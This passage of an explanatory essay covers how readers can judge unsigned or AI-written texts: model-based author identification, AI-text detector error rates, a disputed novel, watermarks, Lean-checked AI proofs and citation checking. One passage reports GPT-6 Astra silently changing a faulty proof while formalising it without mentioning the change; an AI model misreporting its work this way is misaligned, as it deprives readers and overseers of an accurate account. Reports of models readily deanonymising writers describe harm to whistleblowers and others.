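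Fable 5.2's stated confidence is a useful guide to which of its answers to believe. On the public texts, it was right 27 per cent of the time overall. It gave a confidence of 25 per cent or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87 per cent of those were right, which implies that only about 7 per cent of the rest were.

Models identify authors partly from content rather than style. Fable 5.2 named 80 per cent of the journal referees who had cited their own work and 17 per cent of those who had not. One referee for *Nature Sustainability* wrote "I am primarily a wellbeing researcher", discussed a specialist puzzle about income and happiness, and used British spelling. The model correctly named Caspar Kaiser. In another test, Claude Opus 5.5 got five keywords describing a paper and had to name two researchers who worked on that problem. It named one of the paper's authors in 12 per cent of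 cases, compared with 53 per cent when it saw the title and abstract. When it had to name the author from the full text, it was right for 76 per cent of papers.

Whether a model can identify a writer depends mostly on how familiar the writer is to it. Desai and colleagues asked models to rate their familiarity with each name from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified 76 per cent of the ICML reports by referees it rated 3, and none by those it rated 0. Letting a model reason for longer helped most with writers who were slightly familiar to it. On Reddit, its accuracy for them rose from 8 to 38 per cent. Familiarity also mattered when the writer was a machine. Three of the models could almost always tell whether a text came from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, but they did much worse with eight less familiar developers, and attributed nearly all the texts by Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to Claude.

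In April 2026 an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the journalist Kelsey Piper from 125 words of an unpublished draft about a television series. She describes this in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. The model also named her from a school progress report and from a college application essay she had written 15 years before. It could not name friends who had published little, though for one of them it guessed Piper and another person from the same private chat group.

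This is an anecdote about one very prolific writer, Piper. A commenter wondered whether the model guessed her too readily because it had learned that she plays this guessing game. For another commenter, the model first guessed writers listed in that person's account settings, but after they deleted the list, it repeatedly guessed Piper.

Piper thought the model's reasons for naming her were often "absolute nonsense". But when Desai and colleagues checked claims in four models' explanations against web searches, they found support for about 96 per cent. Even so, a true fact about a writer may have played no part in the guess, so a reader should judge the guesses by how often they are right rather than by how convincing the explanations are.

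### How to read a detector's score

Often a reader wants to know only whether a person or a machine wrote a text. An AI detector, software that estimates this, can make two kinds of mistake. Its false positive rate is the share of human texts that it labels as AI, and its false negative rate is the share of AI texts that it misses. Neither is the chance that a flagged text really is AI, which depends also on the base rate, the share of texts of that kind that AI wrote:

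chance that a flagged text is AI = (base rate × share of AI texts caught) ÷ (base rate × share of AI texts caught + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

The table applies this to detectors that catch 97 per cent of AI texts. The base rates are close to those Bestvater and colleagues found for government and university sites, for web pages in general, and for pages dated since ChatGPT's release.

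| False positive rate | If 1% of texts are AI | If 10% are AI | If 35% are AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 10% | 54% | 85% |
| 1% | 49% | 92% | 98% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With the worst detector and the lowest base rate, nine in ten flagged texts are by people. Some tools used to be about that bad. In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024), the company behind a leading detector put one competitor's false positive rate at 9.24 per cent and warned that most of the documents that competitor flagged would be human. According to Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector*, a 2023 study of 14 tools found them "neither accurate nor reliable".

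The best detectors now rarely mistake human writing for AI text. Desai and colleagues tested detectors on 9,687 English texts written by people. Pangram flagged none, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model given only a prompt, flagged one. Each caught 97 per cent of the texts that were entirely AI-written. One of the researchers works at Pangram, but the results do little to favour its product, since general-purpose models matched it and one of them cost less than a tenth as much to run. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from before AI text was common. Pangram also missed about 29 per cent of AI text in languages other than English.

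An average false positive rate can still mislead, because a tester can lower it by adding plenty of unmistakably human text, as Chua (2026) points out in *Which Hunt?*. An accused writer needs to know the rate for writing like theirs. Even one error in 10,000 means 100 false accusations for every million human texts checked. The ghostwriter Sally McGraw told NPR that several detectors had flagged a sample she had written herself, and she has since changed her style (*Your writing was flagged as AI*, 2026). Detectors that learned from similar texts may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. According to the Reuters Institute, some writers now add typos on purpose to look human, though a model can add typos too.

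Detectors still miss AI text more easily than they wrongly flag human text. Epoch AI, a research group, tested three detectors on text in which a model copied a particular author's style. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports that the detectors missed up to one in five of these texts, and between 24 and 29 per cent of the scientific ones. Security researchers at the University of Florida (2026) call commercial detectors "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts". That is a good reason not to punish a student on a score alone. But false positive rates in the larger tests were very low, so a clear "AI" label is strong evidence when the text is ordinary English prose. A "human" label is weaker evidence if the writer had a reason to hide the use of AI.

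The labels are harder to interpret for text that a person wrote and a model polished. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) checked two detectors on essays written before ChatGPT's release. Both seldom labelled these essays "AI", but false alarms rose sharply when the researchers also counted the label "mixed". *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) sets out two ways to classify a lightly edited text, as AI writing or as a person's writing with some help. Whether a flag on such a text is an error depends on whether the rules allow polishing, and the software can't determine that.

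### Whose prose and whose ideas

Hanania's ideal AI user has good ideas but writes badly, so he uses AI for the wording. A lazier user takes a model's ideas and rewrites them by hand. A detector that looks only at wording would flag only the first user's text, although a reader who wants to know what the writer thinks has more reason to object to the second's.

Desai and colleagues therefore asked models to judge separately whether a text's prose and its ideas came from a person or an AI, with ideas covering both what the text says and how it is organised. They included stories that people had written in their own words from a model's plot. On a sample of 860 documents, Fable 5.2 was right about the prose 94 per cent of the time and about the ideas 97 per cent of the time. It spotted 98 per cent of the borrowed plots, but Opus 5.5 spotted only 64 per cent and Gemini 4 Argon, another strong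 model, 30 per cent. The models treated explicitly stated morals as a sign of AI ideas and precise factual detail as a sign of human ones.

This ability is new and may not carry over well to essays and arguments, since the borrowed ideas in the test were plots. Ideas also pass between people and machines in ways that no label records. Someone who argues with a chatbot for an hour and then writes a column may not know which of them thought of the main point.

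### The dispute over Thélyson Orélien's novel

On 21 September 2026 *C'était ça ou mourir*, a novel by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien about a refugee seeking asylum in Canada, won a prize from the French bookseller Fnac. The same day, an anonymous account on X announced that Pangram had classified almost all of it as AI-generated. Four days later the Académie Goncourt, which awards France's most prestigious literary prize, dropped the book from its selection, citing analyses by researchers and journalists and plagiarism that had just come to light (Kahl 2026, *The Author Who Never Used AI*).

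Orélien admitted plagiarism in a column and a short story from years earlier, but denied the accusation about the novel. He said he had sometimes used such tools for research, for example to check foreign idioms, but that no sentence of the book came from a machine.

When the Montreal newspaper *La Presse* ran Orélien's whole novel through the AI detector Pangram, it scored 94 per cent. That figure estimates how much of the text AI wrote, not the probability that Orélien used AI, which could be higher or lower. The Quebec novelist Bryan Perro then tested a book he had published in 2006, and it scored 73 per cent. Other detectors produced different results on the same pages of Orélien's novel.

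How much the score should count depends on how often Pangram is wrong about literary French. Suppose a reader thought there was one chance in ten that a new novel was largely AI-written, and that Pangram catches 97 per cent of such novels. If it wrongly flags one human novel in 10,000, a high score raises the probability to 99.9 per cent. If it wrongly flags one in 20, a high score raises it only to 68 per cent. Perro's result would be surprising at the lower error rate, unless a great many authors tested old books and only his made the news. But Kahl notes that nobody has shown that Pangram misclassifies Haitian French.

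Orélien's Quebec publisher, Boréal, spent weeks unable to determine whether he had used AI. In mid-October it condemned the plagiarism but admitted that it had no proof either way about AI, as Fragasso-Marquis (2026) reported in *Utilisation de l'IA*. Boréal had been helping Orélien gather evidence of how he had written the novel, but days later he gave up the attempt, as Glorieux (2026) also reported in *Allégations d'IA*.

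On 21 October Boréal announced that an outside expert had found AI tags in the metadata of some working files, the information that software stores about a file, such as which program handled it. Boréal ended its relationship with Orélien and said it would not reprint the book. The headline of Euronews' *Thélyson Orélien row* (2026) said that AI had been "used to write" the novel, but Boréal said it did not know how far, and probably never would. *Cette fois, il ne s'agit plus d'un score* (Legouge, 2026) stresses that the traces do not show what the AI did. A tag might come from a program that drafted a chapter or from one that corrected its spelling. According to *Thélyson Orélien admet avoir utilisé l'IA pour ses recherches* (Bossa, 2026), Orélien acknowledged on 21 October that he had used AI for "research". He still denies the accusation and says he will offer no more evidence.

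The score gave Boréal a good reason to ask for drafts, but it could not show what Orélien had contributed. A denial is also hard to back up. The plagiarism was easier to establish because anyone could compare his column with the text it copied.

### Proving where a text came from

Some methods record a text's origin as it is written instead of inferring it afterwards. A watermark is a statistical pattern hidden in a model's choice of words. In John Kirchenbauer and colleagues' 2023 method, a secret key is used to divide the vocabulary at each step into favoured and unfavoured words, and the model chooses favoured words more often than it otherwise would. Anyone with the key can count the favoured words in a text. If half the vocabulary is favoured, 200 words of ordinary text should contain about 100 favoured words, and fewer than one in 50,000 such texts would contain at least 130 by chance.

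Chua thinks the watermarks that Anthropic and others have promised are a good step. They would make false accusations very rare without anyone having to judge style. But a watermark covers only the models whose makers use it. The ADM+S Centre gives the example of Google's SynthID, which can't recognise text from ChatGPT. Rewriting the text also weakens the watermark, and a careful cheat can choose a model without one. A watermark is therefore strong evidence that AI wrote the text, but its absence is only weak evidence that a person did.

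Digital signatures help honest writers identify themselves. A writer uses a private key to produce a code that depends on every character of the text, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the code. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key approved exactly these words, but not who composed them, since a person can sign a chatbot's essay. It still gives readers someone to hold responsible for the claims, whether the signer uses a pseudonym or a legal name.

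Drafts are evidence of how a text was written. Chua thinks handwritten notes from before 2022 are about the only thing that could have cleared Orélien. Dated versions held by an outside company would help writers today, because a forger would have to invent them in order, at the right times. But many honest writers keep no drafts, and that shouldn't count against them.

The easiest method is to ask. The French novelist Sébastien Bailly says that he uses AI, and *Quand un écrivain admet utiliser l'IA, en toute transparence* (Fortin-Gauthier, Volpato and Théroux, 2026) contrasts his openness with Orélien's opacity. Few writers follow Bailly, probably because readers think less of those who do. Suppose a writer who admits to using AI loses 3 points of readers' esteem, and one who hides it and gets caught loses 20. If detectors catch one in ten, a writer who hides it loses 2 points on average,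 so the writer will stay quiet. If they catch half, the average loss is 10 points, and the writer does better to admit it. Better detectors or a smaller penalty for admitting AI use should therefore lead more writers to disclose it.

Readers also learn little from a yes or no about AI use. Chua describes a university course in Dublin that sets levels of permitted AI use, so one assignment might allow it for research and another for brainstorming as well. If a novelist could say "research only" in agreed terms, readers would still have to trust the novelist, but they would at least know what the claim meant.

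### What a reader gains from the name

Identifying an author lets a reader use that author's record. In the earlier example of two sources, one much more reliable than the other, a claim was 83 per cent likely to be true if the better source signed it and 50 per cent likely if nobody did. If a model attributes an unsigned claim to the better source, and such attributions are right 87 per cent of the time, the claim is about 72 per cent likely to be true, which recovers most of the value of the byline.

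A model can identify an author from the text only if the author has a public record. Ramanujan, for example, would have been unidentifiable in 1913, when few people knew his work. If a well-known doctor wrote an unsigned essay on a medicine, a model might well name them. If a hospital pharmacist who had never published wrote it, the model would probably name the wrong person or nobody, and the reader should hold neither answer against the essay.

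People can also forge a style, as forgers of hadith invented chains of transmission. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a Reddit username and the name of a forum, had it write two comments in that person's style, and then asked it who had written them. For people it knew well and could recognise from their real comments, it attributed at least one of the two fakes to the target 45 per cent of the time. Someone could try the same with an essay to borrow a doctor's reputation. Checking for a digital signature would defeat this kind of forgery, which comparing styles can't do.

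Blind review is harmed most, because a referee can now paste a manuscript into a chatbot, and the name it returns can sway the verdict, as names did in the trials of open review. Disguising the prose helps referees more than authors. When Desai and colleagues used a model to disguise the style of referees' reports, Opus 5.5 and Argon identified about 15 per cent of the writers, down from 41 per cent. For research papers, rewriting reduced Opus 5.5's success only from 35 to 31 per cent, because the topic, methods and references still pointed to the authors.

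Identifying the author adds nothing to what the text proves. If a model correctly named a famous cardiologist as the author of the essay on the medicine, the reader would know whose record to look up, but not whether the three trials found what the essay reports. If a detector showed that a chatbot wrote the essay, the trial results would be the same, and someone would still have to check them.

Readers may also lose some testimony altogether, because people who would once have reported a danger at work anonymously may decide to say nothing. Piper expects that within a year or two, companies will be able to paste a former employee's detailed anonymous review into an AI and learn who wrote it. Desai and colleagues worry about whistleblowers, activists and survivors of abuse, and found that the models they tested through developers' interfaces rarely refused to name anyone. Deleting old posts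 doesn't help, since existing models have already learned from them.

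## What a reader can check without trusting the author

A reader who doesn't know who wrote a text can still check some of it. How much they must take on trust depends on the subject. A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, and anyone can look up a quotation in a few minutes, but a reader at home can't tell whether the patients in a trial existed.

### Proofs that a computer checks

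A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so small that a computer can check each one against the basic rules of logic. Writing one used to take years. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its models had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

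Most mathematicians who write computer-checked proofs use a program called Lean. The writer, who may be a person or a language model, states a theorem and its proof in Lean's language. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, and a small part of the program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems. If any step doesn't follow, the kernel rejects the proof, regardless of the author's reputation.

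On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a Lean proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two quantities that anyone can compute from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For large tables both add up an enormous number of products. But there is a shortcut for the determinant that needs relatively few additions and multiplications, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut. Anthropic's proof shows that for an n by n table, the number of operations must grow at least as fast as

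2^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

where c is some fixed positive number and the logarithm is to base 2. A reader can check for themselves that this is more than any polynomial. The polynomial n^k equals 2^(k × log n), so the bound overtakes it once the cube root of log n exceeds k ÷ c. The hard part is the bound itself, which takes a 70-page paper.

The paper claiming a proof of VP ≠ VNP names Claude as its only author. It came with 324 files of Lean code, about 73,000 lines, according to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026). *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, reports that OpenAI released its own proof a few hours later, with a slightly weaker bound and about 440,000 lines of Lean.

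The Lean code certified both proofs well beyond the standard that journals demand, as the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) pointed out the next day in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. A reader now has better grounds for believing this theorem than for believing most published theorems, even though the author's name alone would have given little reason to believe a day-old paper by a program.

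### What Lean leaves to the reader

Lean can check that a statement has a proof, but the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that it can't check whether the statement is the one the author intended. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number greater than 2. Someone might write this in Lean as a claim about all "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. That version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement.

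Someone would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the false version. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. For instance, if the writer accidentally required n to be both even and odd, no number would qualify, and Lean would accept a proof of any conclusion.

VP ≠ VNP needs separate treatment in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0. Plus and minus are the same there, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. A formal theorem about the permanent therefore has to exclude these systems. Anthropic's paper covers them too, so it has to use a different polynomial for them. A reader checking that the code matches the title should look for both the exclusion and the different polynomial.

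Mismatches between a written claim and its Lean code are fairly common. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. In a post on Xena, Buzzard counted 290 theorems with code, and in about 38 of these the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper had Lean code could easily have assumed so. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a website's review of its own 26 Lean files, prompted by Buzzard's post. Six separate kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 sentences on the site overstated what the files proved.

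How much a reader has to check depends on the length of the statement and its definitions, and hardly at all on the length of the proof. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a tool called comparator found this line to match the version in Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics, so a reader can ignore the other 13 million lines. The company Axiom has also had an AI system prove the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and that statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thought the best evidence that they were right was that the system had managed to prove the theorem, because a mistake in them would probably have made the statement false.

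*AIProver* (2026), a system in which models translate mathematics into Lean, uses a test that a person can apply too. The model goes through the English theorem clause by clause and finds the code that expresses each object, condition and conclusion. It then checks the reverse, a step people tend to skip, by looking for anything in the code that isn't in the English, such as an extra condition.

A reader can also check a proof's axioms, the statements that Lean accepts without proof. Mintpath, in *p-neq-np-lean*, claims a machine-verified proof that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Arthanari (2026), in *Lean 4 Machine-Verified Proof of P = NP*, claims the opposite. They can't both be right, and in December 2026 Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* still described the question as open. Mintpath's proof adds two axioms to Lean's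 standard three, so Lean can confirm at most that the conclusion follows from its axioms. On the Lean users' forum, Rute (2025) wrote that every added axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

The kernel can have bugs. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two that a malicious program could have used to get a false theorem accepted. Patrick Hulin found the one described in Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The other could also get past comparator, according to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). Nanoda, an independently written checker, did not share that bug but had one of its own, and Ramana Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Independent checkers protect well against honest mistakes, because two programs seldom have the same flaw, but less well against someone who studies both.

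A correct, faithfully stated theorem can still come with a wrong explanation. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but the proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². A reader can refute this by trying x = 0, where the expression equals 1 and the factorisation gives −1. Asked to turn this proof into Lean, the model used the correct factors without mentioning the change and produced a valid proof. Bastounis and his co-authors found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. For one estimate, OpenAI's paper requires four extra derivatives and the Lean code requires five. The theorem still holds, but a mathematician who wants to reuse that estimate can't rely on Lean for the paper's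 version.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes theorems that Lean has verified, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). That is true of someone who only hears that Lean accepted a proof. But the reader is trusting Lean rather than the author. Lean has no stake in the theorem, anyone can run it again, and people constantly test it on other problems. Friedman's complaint is stronger when it concerns understanding, since a reader can know that a theorem is true without knowing why.

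### Calculations, code and citations

Many arguments outside mathematics contain calculations that a reader can repeat. In 2010 the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that the economies of countries with public debt above 90 per cent of national income had shrunk by 0.1 per cent a year on average. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, obtained their spreadsheet and found that one formula left out five countries. After he and two colleagues corrected this and two questionable choices about data and weighting, the average became growth of 2.2 per cent. Readers did not have to trust an unknown student over two famous economists, because anyone could open the spreadsheet and see the missing rows.

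A reader can check some results using only the numbers in the paper. If 20 people each give a whole-number rating, their total is a whole number, so the average must be a multiple of 0.05. A paper that reports an average of 3.47 for these ratings contains a mistake. Nick Brown and James Heathers applied this test to 71 psychology articles in 2016, and about half contained at least one impossible average. Most such errors are probably typing mistakes or miscounts of participants, so the test is better for finding results that need explaining than for detecting fraud.

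A reader can rerun someone's code to confirm that the published numbers follow from the data and the method. The reader still has to trust that the data are real and that the method suits the question, much as a reader of a proof checked in Lean still has to judge the statement being proved.

Citations take more judgment to check. The reader has to check whether the source exists, whether it contains the quoted words or figures, and whether it supports the claim. The first check became necessary because language models sometimes invent references, but the other two were already needed. Christopher Baethge and Hannah Jergas (2025) pooled studies of citation accuracy in medical journals and found that about 17 per cent of the references did not properly support the claims attached to them. About half of these errors were serious. The clause-by-clause test from *AIProver* also works for citations.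 For example, a writer may cite a trial for the claim that "the medicine does not help patients" but leave out the source's words "over 75" or "after two weeks".

### How many claims to check

Checking every claim in a long text takes too much time, so most readers check a few. Suppose a share f of the claims is false and a reader checks k of them, chosen at random. Each check misses with probability 1 − f, so the chance of finding at least one false claim is

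1 − (1 − f)^k

If 10 per cent of the claims are false, a reader who checks 22 of them has a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one false claim. The table gives the number of checks needed in other cases.

| Share of claims that are false | Checks for a 50% chance of finding one | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 20% | 4 | 11 | 21 |
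| 50% | 1 | 4 | 7 |

The formula assumes a very long text. If a text has only 40 claims and 4 are false, 17 checks are enough for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one false claim, because the reader never checks the same claim twice.

A few checks can expose a text that is mostly invented. Three of the four quotations in the university rector's speech were invented, so checking any two would have exposed at least one. But a few checks can easily miss the errors in a text that is mostly right. A reader who checks 22 claims and finds no errors can be fairly confident that less than a tenth of the text's claims are false. If 1 per cent are false, though, those checks had only a 20 per cent chance of finding one.

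If 17 per cent of citations in ordinary medical articles are faulty, a reader who checks five will find at least one bad one about 61 per cent of the time. One misread source therefore doesn't show that an article is unusually careless or dishonest. An invented source is good evidence that it is, because careful authors almost never produce one.

Random checks work poorly against a deceiver like Magnus's evil twin, who can mislead readers with a single false claim if the conclusion depends on it. Checking 22 of 40 claims at random would find that claim 55 per cent of the time. A reader who first identifies the three or four claims the conclusion depends on, and checks those, will find it every time if checking can reveal it. Random checks of the remaining claims are still useful for measuring how careful the writer is. These claims should be chosen by a random method such as rolling dice,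 because a deceiver can guess which ones people will find easiest to look up.

### Arguments that nobody can verify

Many arguments rest on judgments that no search or calculation can settle, such as what caused something or which of two goods matters more. A reader can still find out what such an argument depends on.

A reader can test an argument by restating it in a few plain sentences without looking at the text. Suppose an unsigned article argues that a city should build a tram line because cities with trams have grown faster. The restated argument needs two premises, that those cities grew faster and that the trams caused the growth. The article may well give four paragraphs of figures for the first premise and no evidence for the second, since writers tend to say most about the points they have evidence for. A reader who can't restate the argument has probably been responding to the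 prose rather than the reasoning.

A reader can find which premises an argument depends on by supposing each one false in turn and checking whether the conclusion still has support. If growing cities build trams because they are already rich, the article's figures could all be correct but would no longer support its recommendation. The weakest essential premise is the one most worth checking. If an argument needs three independent premises with probabilities of 95, 95 and 60 per cent, the probability that all three are true is about 54 per cent. Evidence that raised the third to 95 per cent would raise the combined probability to about 86 per cent.

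The reader should look for the best case for the other side, preferably from someone who believes it, because a writer summarising an opponent tends to choose the objections easiest to answer. A reader who finds both sides completely convincing, as Scott Alexander did with Velikovsky and his critics, has learned that they can't judge the question and may do better to defer to specialists or leave it alone.

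### Ten signs of a wrong proof

All this takes time, and most texts don't deserve it. Aaronson's 2008 blog post *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* offers a way to decide in ten minutes whether a supposed solution to a famous problem is worth reading. He had received so many that reading them all would have left no time for anything else. He admits that the author's identity matters, but to avoid elitism he uses only what he can infer from the text.

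Half of the signs in Scott Aaronson's 2008 blog post "Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong" concern presentation. The paper isn't written in TeX, the standard typesetting software for mathematics, or it becomes vague by the end, ignores previous work, spends pages on standard material, or dwells on the deep implications of its result. Aaronson estimated that the TeX test alone caught at least 60 per cent of wrong breakthroughs. A language model can now remove all five signs in minutes, so their absence means much less than it did then.

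The other half concern substance:

- The authors misunderstand the question.
- Their approach would also prove something much stronger, perhaps something false.
- It conflicts with a known impossibility result that they never mention.
- The paper goes straight into technicalities without a new idea.
- The techniques seem too weak for the problem.

Aaronson compares a paper whose techniques are too weak for its claim to a friend who blindfolds you in Boston, drives for twenty minutes and announces that you are in Beijing. You see Chinese signs and pagoda roofs, but you are more likely to be in Chinatown, since you never crossed an ocean.

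Such signs are much harder to disguise, and they were still useful in 2026. A supposed proof of VP ≠ VNP that never uses the fact that 1 + 1 is not 0 must be wrong, because it would also show that the permanent is hard to compute when 1 + 1 = 0, where it is known to be easy. Aaronson made a similar check in his first remarks on the real proofs. Mathematicians have shown that a large class of methods, called natural proofs, probably can't settle questions like P versus NP, and he noted that both papers end with a technique that should avoid this problem.

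Suppose a specialist receives 1,000 claimed solutions, of which 5 are right, and the signs eliminate 95 per cent of the wrong ones and 20 per cent of the right ones. The specialist then has about 54 papers to read, including 4 of the 5 right ones. This helps the specialist but hurts the author whose correct solution was eliminated. Aaronson says that a paper can fail several tests and be right, or pass all ten and be wrong. *Quick tests for checking whether a new math result is plausible* (2011) also recommends tests like these only for an initial screen. The list is less useful to lay readers, since most of the substantive signs require knowing the field.

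### AI models as checkers

A reader who lacks the knowledge to check a text can ask a language model to do it, but early results were poor. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son et al., 2025) collected 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21 per cent of the errors. Only 6 per cent of the problems it reported were among the 91, though some of the others may have been real.

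Later that year, Federico Bianchi and colleagues ran a checker based on GPT-5 on papers from leading AI conferences and a journal (*To Err Is Human*). Human experts reviewed 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 263, or 83 per cent. Most were minor, such as errors in formulas and tables. The 83 per cent doesn't measure how many mistakes the checker missed. The two studies are hard to compare, since errors serious enough for retraction are rarer and often harder to see than slips in a formula.

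Models have improved a lot since. When Bastounis and his co-authors asked GPT-6 Astra to compare one lemma in the Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean version, it found the discrepancy over derivatives in under four minutes and gave the relevant lines in each. They had told it where to look and that they suspected a mismatch, so the example doesn't show how often a model would notice such a discrepancy unprompted.

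Asking the same model several times helps less than it seems to, because repetition can't catch the errors that the model misses every time. Suppose a model catches 70 per cent of serious errors. If five runs were independent, all five would miss an error only 0.3^5 of the time, or about once in 400. But suppose the model always misses a fifth of the errors, because it repeats the misconception behind them, and catches 87.5 per cent of the rest. It still catches 70 per cent on average, but five runs together would miss about 20 per cent, and so would fifty.

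Different models also make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same developer tended to agree more, and so did more accurate models. A second opinion from another company's model is therefore useful, but less useful than one from an independent expert of the same skill.

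A clean result also means little if the author has already run the text through the same model and fixed everything it flagged.

A reported error is more useful to a reader than a report of no errors, because the reader can often confirm it. If a model reports that a cited paper studied mice, the reader can look at the paper, and the model's reliability then hardly matters. Readers should therefore ask for specific faults and where to find them instead of a verdict. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) went further by inviting the model that audited its formal statements to disprove any it could, since a disproof shows beyond dispute that a statement is wrong.

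*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes a sensible division of labour for Lean projects, in which a model judges whether a formal statement matches the paper and Lean checks the proof. The model can mislabel a statement, but its mistakes can't turn an unproved result into a proved one. Most subjects have no equivalent of Lean, so the model's mistakes reach the reader unchecked. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher describes how he came to suspect that an AI-written solution to one of his own open problems was correct, mostly by repeatedly questioning AI models about it. He found the proof so hard to follow that he thought proving the result himself would be easier.

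### Reading the essay on the medicine

In an afternoon, a reader can apply each of these steps to the unsigned essay about the widely used medicine. The details of this example are invented, but the arithmetic is standard.

The reader first spends ten minutes deciding whether the essay is worth reading. Regulators normally require trials showing a benefit before they approve a medicine, so favourable trials almost certainly exist. An essay that never mentioned them would show one of Aaronson's substantive signs, because it ignores a known result that conflicts with its argument. If the author mentions them, even in one sentence that dismisses them as small, that is enough reason to keep reading.

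Restated, the argument has three premises:

1. Three large trials found no difference between the medicine and a placebo.
2. Trials of that size would have detected any useful effect.
3. No equally good trials found a benefit.

The conclusion depends on the third premise, which the essay doesn't state. A random check of the essay's 40 factual claims might miss it. So the reader checks the three premises and skips the drug's history and usual dose.

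The reader can check the first premise by searching for the titles of the three trials. All three exist, and their abstracts are free to read. The essay's author wrote "no difference", but the abstracts report "no statistically significant difference", meaning any difference was small enough to be due to chance. Each trial had 100 patients on the medicine and 100 on the placebo. Whether that is large depends on the second premise, which the reader can check by doing the calculation or asking a model to do it.

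Suppose patients rated their symptoms on a scale, that ratings within each group typically varied by 8 points (the standard deviation), and that patients would notice an improvement of 2 points. The uncertainty in the difference between two groups of n patients is

8 × √(2 ÷ n)

and a trial usually reports a significant effect when the measured difference is at least 1.96 times this. The table shows how often a trial would detect a real 2-point benefit, how often three trials in a row would miss it, and how strongly three misses would favour the view that the medicine does nothing.

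| Patients in each group | Chance that one trial detects the benefit | Chance that all three miss it | Likelihood ratio of three misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42% | 19% | 4.5 |
| 200 | 71% | 2.6% | 34 |
| 450 | 96% | 0.005% | about 17,000 |

The essay's second premise would be true, and its evidence very strong, if each group had 450 patients. With 100 in each group, the premise is false because each trial was more likely than not to miss a useful effect. A likelihood ratio of 4.5 would raise the reader's initial probability from 5 per cent to about 19 per cent.

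Even that is too generous, because of the third premise. The reader searches for the drug's name and "systematic review", and finds a review that lists twelve trials of about the same size and reports an average benefit of 2 points. If the medicine gives that benefit, about seven of the twelve trials would be expected to miss it, and the chance that at least three would is over 99 per cent. Anyone could have picked three disappointing trials from the list whether or not the medicine worked, so the three in the essay are almost no evidence against it. All twelve together, with about 1,200 patients in each group, are strong evidence for a benefit. The reader ends up less inclined to believe the essay than before reading it.

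If the three trials had been large and the other nine small, the essay might have been right, because the three would then have deserved the most weight. The reader would have needed the review to learn this too.

The reader might have saved time by asking two models from different developers which trials fail to support the claims the essay cites them for. Either model could have pointed out the size of the groups, which the reader could have confirmed in the abstracts. A model asked only whether the essay was accurate might have replied, correctly, that its citations were genuine.

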